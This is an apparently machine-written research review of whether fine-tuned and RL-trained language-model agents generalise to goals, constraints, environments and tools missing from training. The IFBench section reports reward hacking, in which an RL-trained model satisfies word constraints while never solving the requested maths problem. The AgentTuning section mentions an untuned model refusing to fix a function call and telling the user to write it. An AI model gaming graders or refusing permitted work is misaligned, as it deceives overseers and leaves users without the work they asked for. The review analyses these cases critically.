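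Training on narrow tasks is a closer parallel to training an agent on only a few kinds of goal. The model trained on maths problems could answer a question about the names of US states in ordinary prose, although many of its answers ended with four hash marks and a number, as the solutions in its training data did. The chess model mostly replied with chess games, whatever the question. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because chess games begin with few different moves.

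They then adjusted the pretrained model's probabilities with three simple hand-written rules, without further training. The rules made the reply more likely to end as it got longer, penalised words already in it and changed the probability of 15 particular words by fixed amounts. Llama-2 with these rules won 24.4% of comparisons. None of the rules depends on the instruction, so only the pretrained model connected the reply to the instruction.

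This evidence strongly favours the second of the three explanations, that fine-tuning exposes an ability the model already has, at least for everyday requests such as recipes and biographies. But pretraining may include instruction data. Hewitt and colleagues could not rule this out for Llama-2, and they chose OLMo partly because its developers had not intentionally included any. Pretrained models also differ in whether they follow instructions. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) reports that pretrained Qwen-2.5 models already do, while Gemma-2 models do not. It found a similar difference in how easily the models could be steered towards explaining things by analogy, though that is only one style of reply.

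These results seem to conflict with FLAN, which did much worse when Wei and colleagues removed the instructions. One likely reason is that the version without instructions kept the task inputs. This may have trained the model to guess the task from the input, which would hurt its performance when an instruction later appeared. Response tuning leaves the input empty, so the model doesn't learn to do this. The tests also differed, since FLAN was scored on whether its benchmark answers were correct, while Hewitt and colleagues asked a judge which reply was better.

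Response tuning did slightly worse than instruction tuning, so models may still learn something from goal labels. An agent may depend on these labels more, because pretraining text is full of questions followed by answers but probably contains far fewer records that pair a goal with every command and observation on the way to achieving it.

### Constraints missing from training

Unusual requirements are a better test of whether training teaches something new. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFBench, 300 prompts that combine user requests with 58 new constraints. One constraint requires the reply to contain two statements for every question, and another requires every $N$th word to be in French. A short program checks whether the reply satisfies the constraint.

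An older benchmark, IFEval, has 25 types of constraint, and many models score above 80% on it. In 2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench, which uses new constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that models had overfitted to the IFEval constraints. This is plausible, but the researchers also chose the new constraints to be challenging, so some of the gap may arise because IFBench is harder.

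They report scores for different stages in the training of Tülu 3, a model with 8 billion parameters:

| Training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.8 | 20.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then preference training | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| Both, then RL on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 |

Preference training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. In the RL stage, the model generated its own replies and received a reward for satisfying constraints. The constraints came from IFEval and a set of 29 new training constraints, and none overlapped with IFBench. RL therefore improved performance on constraints the model had not been trained on.

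The supervised score of 20.7 is weak evidence of generalisation to unseen constraints. But we can't credit RL itself with the whole rise to 44.6, because the RL stage also added a lot of practice with constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues did not run supervised fine-tuning on the same constraints. Their closest comparison was between DPO and RL on identical prompts. On IFBench's unseen constraints, DPO reached 25.2 and RL reached 28.6 when starting from the supervised model, and they reached 29.3 and 30.6 when starting from the preference-trained model. RL's lead was much larger on IFEval, whose constraints were part of the training, at about 9 and 10 points.

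The range of numbers used in training constraints also matters. In one experiment, a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than models trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on exactly those values, and often better. Some skills transfer between types of constraint. *VerIF* (2025) reports that RL on five types improved performance on most of the types in IFEval, including some that were not in the training data, although the gains were larger for the trained types.

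A model can also satisfy the constraints while neglecting the request. One of the RL-trained models received a maths problem about a flower shop, with instructions to include certain words and highlight parts of the answer. It repeated the required words in bold and never solved the problem. Adding a second reward for general quality reduced this tendency, but the model trained this way scored only 30 on IFBench. Counting satisfied constraints can therefore overstate how well a model follows instructions.

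Scores have risen since the low results of 2025. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports 83.13% on IFBench for a model whose reinforcement learning began with a stage on instruction following. This shows that models can learn to satisfy such constraints, but it is weak evidence of what supervised fine-tuning alone can achieve. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) criticises the benchmark for ignoring whether the reply answers the request, and presents evidence that this omission affects the assessment of frontier models.

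Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, try to stop models from neglecting the request when they are trained to follow constraints. Their training prompts ask for a whole document based on an outline, with each constraint applying only to certain sections, and the score covers the main task as well as the constraints. They found that models trained on this data neglected the request much less than models trained on the constraints released with IFBench.

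### What a single reply leaves out

In all of these tests, the prompt contains everything the model needs to know about the task. A household agent, by contrast, has to find out where the cup is, and what it finds should change what it does next. IFBench has a multi-turn version in which the model must rewrite an earlier reply to meet a constraint, but the earlier turns are fixed in advance, so nothing the model writes affects what it sees.

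Single replies also have no lasting effects on an environment. A bad translation leaves the original sentence intact, and the user can ask for another. An agent that breaks the only cup it needs for a task can't try again, and a test of single replies can't measure whether an agent avoids such mistakes.

Single replies are also easier to score. FLAN's tests compare answers with references, Hewitt and colleagues used a judge that compares two texts, and IFBench runs a program on the reply. In each case, the user asked for the text itself. A model told to "put a clean cup on the desk" could describe every step correctly and announce that it had finished, yet leave the cup dirty in the cabinet, so scoring an agent requires checking the cup and the desk.

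## Controlled experiments in small simulated worlds

A simulator keeps track of every object, so a program can check whether an agent achieved its goal. Researchers can also decide which goals to leave out of training, then run the agent on those goals hundreds of times. The models in these experiments are mostly small by present standards, but it is fairly clear what their fine-tuning data lacked. Some agents learned by imitation and others by reinforcement learning, so their results need to be considered separately.

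### Plates that never went in the fridge

In *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making*, Li and colleagues used VirtualHome, a simulated 3D house in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. A goal lists several conditions, such as "put two apples inside the fridge", and the agent has 70 steps to meet them all. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early pretrained language model, by behavioural cloning on 20,000 trajectories from a planning program. The planner had information the agent lacked, such as the preconditions and effects of every command.

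The model receives the goal, the history and the current observation as one sequence. A small added network then uses the average of the model's outputs to choose a verb and an object, so the model doesn't write commands as text. The agent picks the most probable command that is currently valid, which rules out many mistakes that a text-writing agent could make.

Familiar tasks drew on 37 kinds of condition, and the novel tasks drew on 22 others, such as a plate inside the fridge. According to Li and colleagues, the novel tasks had two to eight conditions each and the familiar ones had two to ten, so longer goals can't explain lower success. These are the percentages of tasks completed, with 500 attempts per figure:

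| Version of the agent | Familiar tasks | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, then fine-tuned | 87.6% | 58.2% |
| Same network without pretraining | 90.8% | 47.0% |
| Pretrained weights frozen, only the added parts trained | 51.2% | 17.0% |
| Pretrained, with the goal averaged into one vector (and likewise the history and observation) | 74.0% | 2.0% |

An agent trained by imitation solved more than half of the new combinations. Pretraining contributed 11.2 percentage points of that, but slightly lowered success on familiar tasks. The network without pretraining solved 47%, so most of the ability to recombine came from imitating varied demonstrations with a suitable network. The paper's headline gain of 43.6 points is over simpler networks without pretraining, so it combines the benefits of pretraining and architecture.

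The agent in the last row, which averages the words of its goal, completed 74% of familiar tasks and almost none of the new ones, so a test on familiar goals alone would have missed its failure to generalise. Averaging loses the information about what goes where, because "plate in the fridge, apple on the table" has the same average as "apple in the fridge, plate on the table". An agent can often complete training tasks without this information because only certain pairings occur in training.

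Some failures of the full agent looked competent. In one, the agent could evidently carry food to the fridge, but it put cutlets there instead of the salmon specified in the goal.

### Replacing the words with random ones

The new combinations might have been easy because GPT-2 had read about plates and fridges. Li and colleagues tested this by removing the meaning of the words before fine-tuning. In one version they replaced each word with a number and trained new input representations for the numbers. In another they shuffled the model's whole vocabulary, so that a goal about a fork and a table became something like "brought wise character trees fine yet". Both versions kept the pretrained weights in the rest of the network. These are their success rates on new combinations:

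| Encoding | 500 demonstrations | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.2% | 26.8% | 46.0% | 58.2% |
| Numbers | 18.0% | 18.8% | 45.5% | 57.8% |
| Shuffled vocabulary | 18.6% | 27.0% | 47.2% | 58.8% |

English helped a little when demonstrations were scarce, but with 20,000 demonstrations, the three versions performed about equally well. So knowing what plates and fridges are can't explain the success on new combinations. Pretraining still seems to have helped, since the shuffled version beat the network without pretraining by almost 12 points. Li and colleagues conclude that pretraining gives a network a general ability to process sequences, which is useful even when the sequences aren't language.

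However, the shuffling was consistent, so the random word that stood for "plate" in the goal also stood for "plate" in the observation. A network could learn to find the object whose name matches the goal, pick it up, and take it to the place whose name matches. That rule works for any pairing. It is a form of goal-directed behaviour, but it's narrower than working out how to bring about an arbitrary outcome.

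Doubling the demonstrations from 10,000 to 20,000 left the English version at 58.2%. This fits the theoretical point that more demonstrations from the same source don't supply missing pairs of situation and goal, although one plateau in one environment is only modest evidence.

### Learning from the agent's own attempts

Li and colleagues also trained an agent without the planner. The agent attempted tasks with a mix of random commands and commands it chose itself. A program then applied hindsight relabelling to useful stretches of failed attempts, and the agent learned to imitate the relabelled records before trying again. This training is supervised, but it is closer to RL than cloning a fixed set of demonstrations is.

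The tasks had only one condition each, so the results aren't comparable with the earlier ones. The imitation-trained agent completed 46.7% of familiar tasks and 25.5% (±4.1 points) of new combinations. PPO, a standard RL algorithm, completed none when it started from the same kind of network without imitation training, presumably because it almost never received a reward. Starting PPO from the imitation-trained agent raised success to 53.7% on familiar tasks and 27.8% (±2.7 points) on new combinations. The second gain is smaller than the margins of error, so it isn't good evidence that RL improved performance on new combinations.

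The new combinations are also less certain to be unseen in this experiment. An agent exploring at random may put a plate in the fridge, and relabelling turns that action into a training example for a goal the researchers meant to withhold. The goals remain unseen only if the program removes such examples.

Li and colleagues' other environment was BabyAI, a grid world with instructions such as "put the blue key next to the purple ball". With 500 demonstrations, the fine-tuned GPT-2 succeeded at placing one object next to another 93.0% of the time, compared with 16.8% for the benchmark's original network. With 10,000, both exceeded 97% on every task. They used the benchmark's standard split into training and test data, which varies room layouts and goals together, so BabyAI mainly tests new environments and is weaker evidence about unseen goals than VirtualHome.

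### An instruction-tuned model that learns by trial and error

In *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) converted BabyAI into a text game and trained an agent in it with RL, using a method they call GLAM. The agent started as Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model with 780 million parameters. At each step it received the goal, a list of six commands, its last two actions and its last three observations, such as "You see a green ball 3 steps forward".

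Flan-T5 didn't generate free text. GLAM computed the probability of every token $w_j$ in each command $a$, given the prompt $p$, and multiplied them. It then normalised across the six commands:

$$\pi(a\mid p)=\frac{\prod_j P(w_j\mid p,w_{<j})}{\sum_{a'}\prod_j P(w'_j\mid p,w'_{<j})}$$

The program sampled a command from this distribution and ran it. The agent received a reward for completing a task, with larger rewards for quicker solutions, and PPO updated the whole model. Training took 1.5 million steps on a random mix of tasks: going to an object, picking one up, putting one next to another, unlocking a door, and picking up one object before going to another. Each room also contained eight irrelevant objects.

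Before RL, Flan-T5 succeeded on 11% of test episodes, while choosing commands at random succeeded on 15%. Instruction tuning on single replies had given this model no measurable ability to act in the game. It's a small model, and nobody tuned the prompt for it, so a current model might do much better. Pretraining was still a useful starting point. After RL the agent reached 89%, but a version of the network that kept only its pretrained word embeddings stayed below 20%.

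Carta and colleagues then changed the test in several ways without further training. The figures are success rates with the paper's 99% confidence intervals:

| Test | What was new | RL agent | Random commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks, unchanged | Nothing | 0.89 ± 0.05 | 0.15 ± 0.05 |
| Withheld pairs of colour and object | Combination | 0.87 ± 0.03 | 0.15 ± 0.05 |
| Objects renamed with ordinary nouns | Object names | 0.87 ± 0.05 | 0.15 ± 0.05 |
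| Objects and colours renamed with invented words | Object names | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.15 ± 0.05 |
| Pick up one object and then another | Combination | 0.12 ± 0.06 | 0.05 ± 0.05 |
| Commands renamed with synonyms | Command names | 0.12 ± 0.12 | 0.15 ± 0.05 |
| "Go to" tasks entirely in French | Wording of everything | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.30 ± 0.05 |

The agent coped well with objects it had never had as goals. Training excluded every goal involving a yellow box, a red key, a red door, a green ball or a grey door, though these things still appeared in the rooms. The agent did about as well with them as with familiar goals. It also did well when a red key became a "faze dax". (The paper's text reports a 13% drop with invented words, but its table of results shows a fall only from 0.89 to 0.88.)

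Combining two familiar tasks was much harder. The agent succeeded at picking up two objects only 12% of the time, and the interval for that rate overlaps the one for random commands, so the experiment doesn't establish that the agent was better than chance. The 89% average is a poor baseline for this result because it mostly reflects easier tasks, such as going to an object. The agent had barely learned the most similar training tasks, succeeding on 22% of those worded "pick up A then go to B" and 17% of those worded "go to B after you pick up A".

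The new task also requires the agent to drop the first object before picking up the second, which no training task required. The low score may therefore come from poor learning of two-part goals, failure to recombine them, or both. An agent that had already mastered both parts would give a cleaner test.

### Renamed commands and French

Replacing "go forward" with "move ahead" leaves the goal unchanged, so it isn't a test of an unseen goal in any of the six senses. It resembles the renaming test by Gu and colleagues, but the result was worse. The agent fell to 12%, while random commands scored 15%. Carta and colleagues regard this as an improvement on Flan-T5, which scored even lower before RL, and suggest that learning some words also helped with their synonyms. But the improvement is hard to interpret because both scores are below random.

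GLAM's formula may explain why new command names are so damaging. RL made the tokens in "go forward" more likely in certain situations, but any effect on "move ahead" is indirect and depends on how similarly the model represents the two phrases. New object names don't cause this problem, because the agent can still output the commands it practised.

In French, the agent scored 2%, compared with 30% for random commands. A policy can do worse than chance if it keeps repeating a useless command, while random commands at least move it around the room. RL did not cause this weakness, since Flan-T5 scored only 3% in French before RL. But when only the commands were in French, the model scored 26% before RL and 15% afterwards, so training in English had apparently made it worse at using French commands.

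### Cloning compared with RL

Carta and colleagues also compared RL with behavioural cloning, using only "Go to" tasks. The RL agent practised for 400,000 steps. One clone learned from 400,000 steps recorded from an RL-trained agent, and another learned from 400,000 steps recorded from a hand-written bot that always succeeded. At the test, each agent faced familiar words and then invented names for objects and colours. The conference version of the paper, *Grounding LLMs in Interactive Environments with Online RL*, gives these success rates:

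| Training | Familiar words | Invented words |
|---|---|---|
| RL | 0.82 ± 0.02 | 0.74 ± 0.004 |
| Cloning the RL agent | 0.69 ± 0.08 | 0.70 ± 0.07 |
| Cloning the perfect bot | 0.73 ± 0.07 | 0.63 ± 0.08 |

Random commands succeed on 30% of these tasks, so all three agents had learned something that carried over to invented names. Carta and colleagues say that invented words affected the RL agent less than the bot's clone, but their success rates fell by 8 and 10 points respectively, and a 2-point difference is far too small to support that claim. The RL agent's two intervals don't overlap, whereas the bot clone's do. The success rate of the RL agent's clone didn't fall at all, although the clone learned from records of the RL agent.

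RL did have an advantage in absolute success. With familiar words, the RL agent's interval lies above that of its own clone and just touches that of the bot's clone. With invented words, it lies above the interval of the bot's clone but inside that of the RL agent's clone. These results are at most evidence that RL produced a better agent overall, not that the agent's skills transferred better to new names.

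Even that conclusion is tentative, because the intervals rest on two training runs per method. Carta and colleagues calculate them as

$$\hat p \pm 2.58\,\frac{\hat\tau}{\sqrt{s}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the average success rate, $\hat\tau$ is the standard deviation between runs and $s$ is the number of runs. With two runs, the half-width is simply 1.29 times the difference between them. The ±0.12 for synonymous commands, for example, means that one agent succeeded about 7% of the time and the other about 17%.

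The multiplier of 2.58 is correct only if we know how much runs vary. We have only two runs to estimate this from, so the usual correction for small samples replaces 2.58 with 63.7, which makes most of the intervals too wide to be useful. Carta and colleagues tested each agent on 1,000 episodes, so we know fairly well how those particular agents performed, but much less about what another training run would produce.

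The comparison may also understate what cloning can do. The clones made a single pass through their data, while PPO made four passes through each batch of experience. A clone of a perfect bot succeeded only 73% of the time. It may have drifted into unfamiliar situations, and it may also have lacked information that the bot had, since its prompt included only the last three observations. More passes or a longer history might have helped.

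### Other training methods

TEDUO (Pouplin et al., 2024) combines imitation and RL. It starts with recorded steps that have no goal labels, labels them, and uses offline RL to find good actions for each training goal. A language model then learns to predict those actions through supervised fine-tuning. As with GOAT, success on unseen goals would be evidence for imitating actions selected by a value-based method, more than for cloning recorded actions directly.

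LLaRP (Szot et al., 2023) freezes a pretrained language model and uses RL alone to train added parts that convert camera images into inputs for the model and the model's outputs into actions. It succeeded on 42% of 1,000 unseen household tasks. Freezing GPT-2 had been very harmful in VirtualHome, so a frozen model can evidently be more useful in another set-up, but the two projects differ in too many ways to tell why. The 1,000 tasks include both paraphrased instructions and tasks that need new behaviour, and the 42% figure doesn't separate them.

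HERAKLES (2025) also uses RL, but a language model chooses intermediate goals and a smaller network carries them out. Its tests cover familiar goals that the agent must achieve repeatedly, familiar goals restated with synonyms, and goals related to those in training. This hierarchy can make a new goal much easier to achieve. If the smaller network can already wash a cup, the language model only has to set a clean cup as an intermediate goal at the right time. Success then depends on the smaller network's skills as well as on how the language model interprets the goal.

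### Why some kinds of novelty are easier

The experiments cover several of the six kinds of novelty, but not evenly:

| Experiment | Training | What was new | Kind of novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirtualHome | Cloning a planner | Pairings of object and place | Combination |
| VirtualHome | Imitating its own relabelled attempts | Pairings of object and place | Combination |
| BabyAI | Cloning | Room layouts, with varied goals | Mainly environment |
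| GLAM | RL | Names of objects and colours | Object, in name only |
| GLAM | RL | Pairings of colour and object; two pick-ups in a row | Combination |
| GLAM | RL | French goals, observations and commands | Wording |
| GLAM's comparison | Cloning an RL agent or a bot | Names of objects and colours | Object, in name only |
| TEDUO | Supervised, on actions chosen by offline RL | Goals and starting situations | Several, depending on the goal |
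| LLaRP | RL | Paraphrases and required behaviour | Wording and new tasks |
| HERAKLES | RL, with a separate network for skills | Repeated, synonymous and related goals | Length, wording and related tasks |

Consistent renaming is a weak test because it leaves the right command unchanged. Let $\sigma$ be a rule that replaces every object name with a new one, in both the goal $g$ and the history $h$. The best policy $\pi^*$ then satisfies

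$$\pi^*(a\mid\sigma(h),\sigma(g))=\pi^*(a\mid h,g)$$

An agent told to go to the "faze dax" only needs to find those two words in its observation and walk to the location listed beside them, without knowing what a dax is. The dax behaves exactly as the red key did, so only its name is new. A vase in the household game would be a harder substitution if it could break in the sink, because it would then behave differently from the object it replaced.

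Withheld pairs of colour and object are almost as easy, even though they count as new combinations. The location of the yellow box determines what the agent should do, and its colour only distinguishes it from other boxes. This probably explains why GLAM's agent scored 87% on one kind of new combination and 12% on another.

Rewording is a harder test if only the goal is reworded and the observations are not. Suppose the goal is to find "something that opens a door" and the observation mentions a key. The agent couldn't succeed by matching words and would have to know what a key does. But once it has identified the key, it can reuse a familiar sequence of commands, so success would show that it understood the reworded goal, not that it could find a new way to act.

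A recombined goal can require a sequence of commands that no training record contains. The VirtualHome test requires this to some extent, but an agent can still fetch the plate as it did for other plate goals and then use the fridge as it did for other food. Picking up two objects in a row is a stronger test, because the agent must drop the first object before it can pick up the second.

Goals with a new kind of outcome lack even the familiar pattern of fetching and placing. For example, "Leave nothing on the desk" specifies neither the objects to move nor a destination, so the agent has to work out both. Neither the VirtualHome cloning tests nor GLAM's cloning comparison included a goal like this, or one longer than those in training.

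## Fine-tuned agents on unfamiliar tasks and environments

Agent benchmarks include goals such as buying a product on a website, querying a database or running a science experiment, a wider range than in the simulated worlds above. The models are also larger and write their commands as text. But it's harder to tell what is new about a test goal, because the environment, the commands and the goals usually all change together.

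In their survey, Zhang and colleagues define an agent's generalisability as consistently high performance across instructions, tasks, environments and domains, especially those missing from its fine-tuning data. Improvement alone doesn't meet this definition. An agent whose score on an unfamiliar benchmark rises from 1% to 4% has learned something that transfers, but it still fails nearly every task. We therefore need both the score after fine-tuning and the change from the untuned model.

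### From attempts to training data

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentTuning*, fine-tuned one model on trajectories from several kinds of agent task, which they believed nobody had done before. They prepared the data as follows:

1. Collect instructions for six environments. Four had training sets. For the other two, the researchers had GPT-4 write new tasks or adapted questions from an existing dataset.
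2. Let GPT-4 attempt the tasks, with one worked example in its prompt. Before each command it writes a short piece of reasoning, called a thought. (GPT-3.5 made some of the attempts at web tasks.)
3. Score each attempt from 0 to 1 and keep only those that score 1. For Mind2Web, a hard web-navigation task, two thirds was enough.
4. Turn each remaining attempt into a conversation and train the model on its own side of it.

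The final dataset contains 1,866 trajectories from 35,341 instructions. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on filtered attempts did better than one trained on unfiltered attempts, both in the training environments and in new ones. But filtering also removes goals that GPT-4 couldn't achieve, so the training data lean towards easier tasks.

Zeng and colleagues mixed these trajectories with ordinary conversations between users and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Training maximises

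$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{general}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $x$ is the instruction and history, $y$ is the response and $\eta$ is the weight on agent data. They set $\eta$ to 0.2 because that value worked best for the 7-billion-parameter model on the held-out tasks. The held-out tasks therefore had some influence on training, which may flatter the results slightly.

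### Six environments in training and six held out

The starting models were the chat versions of Llama 2, which could already follow instructions. These are their scores before and after fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 100. Some are success rates, and others include partial credit.

| Environment | In training? | 7B before | 7B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household) | Yes | 2.0 | 84.0 | 6.0 | 86.0 |
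| WebShop (shopping) | Yes | 4.4 | 63.6 | 1.5 | 64.9 |
| Mind2Web (websites) | Yes | 3.7 | 6.4 | 0.2 | 13.5 |
| Knowledge graph | Yes | 0.0 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 47.0 |
| Operating system | Yes | 8.3 | 17.4 | 9.0 | 21.5 |
| Database | Yes | 0.3 | 30.6 | 9.3 | 37.7 |
| ScienceWorld (experiments) | No | 5.9 | 13.7 | 7.9 | 20.8 |
| MiniWoB++ (simple computer tasks) | No | 0.0 | 28.9 | 0.7 | 60.7 |
| WebArena (realistic websites) | No | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
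| HotpotQA (questions using Wikipedia) | No | 22.6 | 22.3 | 37.5 | 41.6 |
| ReWOO (planning without observations) | No | 48.3 | 50.9 | 55.1 | 66.0 |
| Card game | No | 0.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 23.5 |

The largest model improved in all six new environments, where its average came close to GPT-3.5's. The smallest model got slightly worse in two of them.

MiniWoB++ accounts for more than a third of the largest model's average gain in new environments. Before fine-tuning, that model scored 0.7% on MiniWoB++ and the 13-billion-parameter model scored 19.6%. A larger model from the same family is unlikely to be so much worse at clicking buttons, so it probably failed because its output was unusable. In three of the training environments, Zeng and colleagues found that untuned models often made errors of this kind, such as repeating themselves or issuing invalid commands. In one case, the model refused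 to correct a faulty function call and told the user to write the function. They conclude that Llama 2 already had the ability to act and that fine-tuning activated it, which is the second of the three explanations.

They also trained models on each half of the mixture alone. Their overall index scales each task so that the average score among the models they evaluated is 1, then averages the tasks. These are the results for the held-out environments:

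| Fine-tuning data | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Trajectories only | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Conversations only | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Both | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.40 |

For the two smaller models, training on ordinary conversations produced almost all of the gain in new environments. Fine-tuning on trajectories alone made these models much worse than before. At 70 billion parameters, adding trajectories to the conversations raised the index by 0.42. This is the study's best evidence that imitating agents in some environments helps in others, though it comes from one model size. It also doesn't show whether the model learned about goals or about the routine of reading an observation and issuing a valid command.

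### Reworded commands and corrected mistakes

Two later systems tried to make agents transfer better. Agent-FLAN (2024) builds on AgentTuning and concentrates on training the thoughts, while AgentGym (2024) uses a larger range of environments. Fu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRefine*, retrained both on newer models and compared them with a system of their own. These are success rates for 8-billion-parameter models from the LLaMA-3 family, with an asterisk where the environment was part of the system's training:

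| System | ALFWorld | ALFWorld, commands reworded | BabyAI | ScienceWorld | Planning puzzles | Text adventures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 22.4% | 21.2% | 45.5% | 7.8% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| AgentGym | 61.9%* | 31.2%* | 47.3%* | 18.9%* | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Agent-FLAN | 67.2%* | 30.9%* | 25.0% | 1.1% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| AgentRefine | 44.8% | 49.3% | 37.5% | 14.4% | 16.6% | 10.0% |

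The column for reworded commands averages five versions of ALFWorld in which the commands keep their meaning but use different words or word order. Agent-FLAN's success rate fell by more than half on average, and to 1.5% in the worst version. The agent was relying on the exact form of the commands, as in the renaming test by Gu and colleagues. Agent-FLAN also repeated ALFWorld behaviour in ScienceWorld. When told that a fork was in the bedroom, it searched the kitchen and tried to visit drawers and countertops, which exist in ALFWorld but not in ScienceWorld.

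AgentRefine's steady score is less impressive than it looks, because it never trained on ALFWorld and so had not learned to depend on that environment's command names. Rewording the commands of an environment it did train on would be a fairer comparison.

To create varied training data, Fu and colleagues had GPT-4o invent environments. Starting from a description of a person, such as their job and interests, it wrote a setting with objects, a task and a list of commands. It then played both the player and the game master, and each trajectory had to contain at least two mistakes that the player went on to correct. Training minimises

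$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}(A_i)\,\log\pi_\theta(T_i,A_i\mid I,h_i)$$

Here $T_i$ is the thought at turn $i$, $A_i$ the command, $I$ the instruction and $h_i$ the history. The factor $\mathbf{1}(A_i)$ is 1 for a correct command and 0 for a mistake. The model therefore learns to respond to mistakes in its input but not to make them. This resembles DAgger, except that GPT-4o made up the mistakes, so they may differ from those the model being trained would make.

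Including corrected mistakes in the training data helped in some environments. With 8,000 training examples, replacing the data with error-free trajectories lowered success on planning puzzles from 21.7% to 11.7% and on BabyAI from 37.1% to 30.4%, but made almost no difference on ALFWorld. Training the model to reproduce the mistakes as well was worse, and lowered success on ALFWorld from 48.5% to 29.9%.

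Some of the effects rest on very few tasks. Fu and colleagues stress a 43% fall on ScienceWorld when the corrections were left out of the training loss. The score fell from 7.7% to 4.4%, which is about three tasks if the test set has 90, a size consistent with all the reported scores. A measure that gives partial credit fell from 33.1 to 22.7, which is stronger evidence of an effect.

Some evidence suggests that training in more varied environments helps. Performance rose as the training set grew from 4,000 to 64,000 examples, but the larger sets also included more environments, so the gain could have come from variety, quantity or both.

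The comparison with LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct doesn't measure the effect of fine-tuning either, because AgentRefine started from the pretrained model, whereas Meta had given the Instruct version its own extensive training, including RL. In the 70-billion-parameter comparison, the Instruct model equalled AgentRefine on ALFWorld and beat it in the other four environments, scoring 42.2% to AgentRefine's 17.7% on ScienceWorld. A fine-tuned agent can therefore transfer better than earlier ones and still do worse than a good general-purpose model.

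### Withholding kinds of household task

In all these comparisons, the environment changed along with the goals. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026) kept the environment the same and withheld some types of task from training. It began with a plain supervised baseline that imitated a scripted expert's successful trajectories. The baseline used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged. On ALFWorld's official unseen set, this raised Qwen 2.5-7B's score from 29.9% to 94.1%, above the expert's 89.6%. All six task types occur in training, so a score this high mostly shows that the official test has become too easy.

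They then trained only on three task types: placing an object, cleaning an object and placing it, and examining an object under a lamp. They tested on the other three, which involve heating an object, cooling an object or placing two objects. They divided ScienceWorld similarly, training on tasks such as boiling and finding animals, and testing on others such as growing plants and mixing paint.

They also tested retrieval. Before an attempt, a program searches a collection of recorded trajectories for the two whose task descriptions are most similar to the current one, then adds them to the prompt. These are the results for Ministral 3-8B:

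| Version | ALFWorld, trained types | ALFWorld, withheld types | ScienceWorld, trained types | ScienceWorld, withheld types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 8.2% | 0.0% | 14.4% | 5.1% |
| Untuned, with retrieval | 54.8% | 47.5% | 43.5% | 18.8% |
| Fine-tuned | 98.6% | 34.4% | 38.8% | 15.6% |
| Fine-tuned, retrieval at test only | 97.3% | 67.2% | 54.1% | 28.1% |
| Fine-tuned with retrieval, and retrieval at test | 97.3% | 88.5% | 58.8% | 42.2% |

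Imitating other types of task taught the fine-tuned model to do some tasks of the withheld types. It solved 34.4% of them, while the untuned model solved none. Ferraz and colleagues describe the fine-tuned model's performance on these types as a collapse, since it falls from 98.6%. Learning the format explains part of the gain over the untuned model. With two trajectories from the training types in its prompt, which show the format but not the withheld tasks, the untuned model solved 11.5%.

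The gain did not appear in every model. After fine-tuning, Gemma 3-4B scored 61.6% on the task types it was trained on but solved only one of the 61 withheld tasks. It had solved about one task in the entire test before fine-tuning, so there was no measurable transfer.

The best version, which used retrieval in both training and testing, needs careful interpretation because the collection it searched at test time contained expert trajectories of the withheld task types. An agent asked to heat a cup could read how an expert had heated something similar. Although the fine-tuning data lacked these goals, the prompt included worked examples of them. The model had learned to use such examples, and this skill transferred well. This was especially clear with Gemma, which scored 3.3% on the withheld ALFWorld types with retrieval only at test time, and 73.8% when it was also trained with retrieval.

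When there was nothing to retrieve, Ministral lost most of this advantage. It still did well on ALFWorld with only five expert trajectories for each withheld type. It also benefited from reading its first attempt at the same task before trying again, even though all 61 first attempts had failed. A failed attempt can't show how to achieve the goal, so the agent must have used information about the house or about what didn't work. But on ScienceWorld, reading its own attempts made the agent worse.

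### New software tools

Min, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *GOAT*, trained agents to combine software tools. Their system is unrelated to Yang and colleagues' offline method of the same name. Finding a film's keywords, for example, requires one function that finds the film's identification number and another that takes that number and returns the keywords.

Their program works out which functions' outputs can serve as inputs to other functions. It picks a connected sequence of up to four functions, runs them, then has a language model write a request that the sequence would satisfy. Writing the goal after the actions is close to hindsight relabelling, and it ensures every training request has a working solution. With Llama-2-13B, this order gave 28.1% success on a set of Spotify tasks, compared with 17.5% when the language model wrote the request first.

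Their benchmark has 360 tasks that use functions from training with different input values, and 300 that involve tools absent from training. These are the scores of Llama-3-8B before and after fine-tuning:

| Measure | Seen tools | Unseen tools |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of functions, several tools | 9.7 → 59.4 | 15.5 → 42.5 |
| Choice of functions, one tool | 18.2 → 69.1 | 18.5 → 42.3 |
| Success, several tools | 7.2% → 12.3% | 13.5% → 21.2% |
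| Success, one tool | 7.9% → 16.5% | 21.2% → 28.8% |

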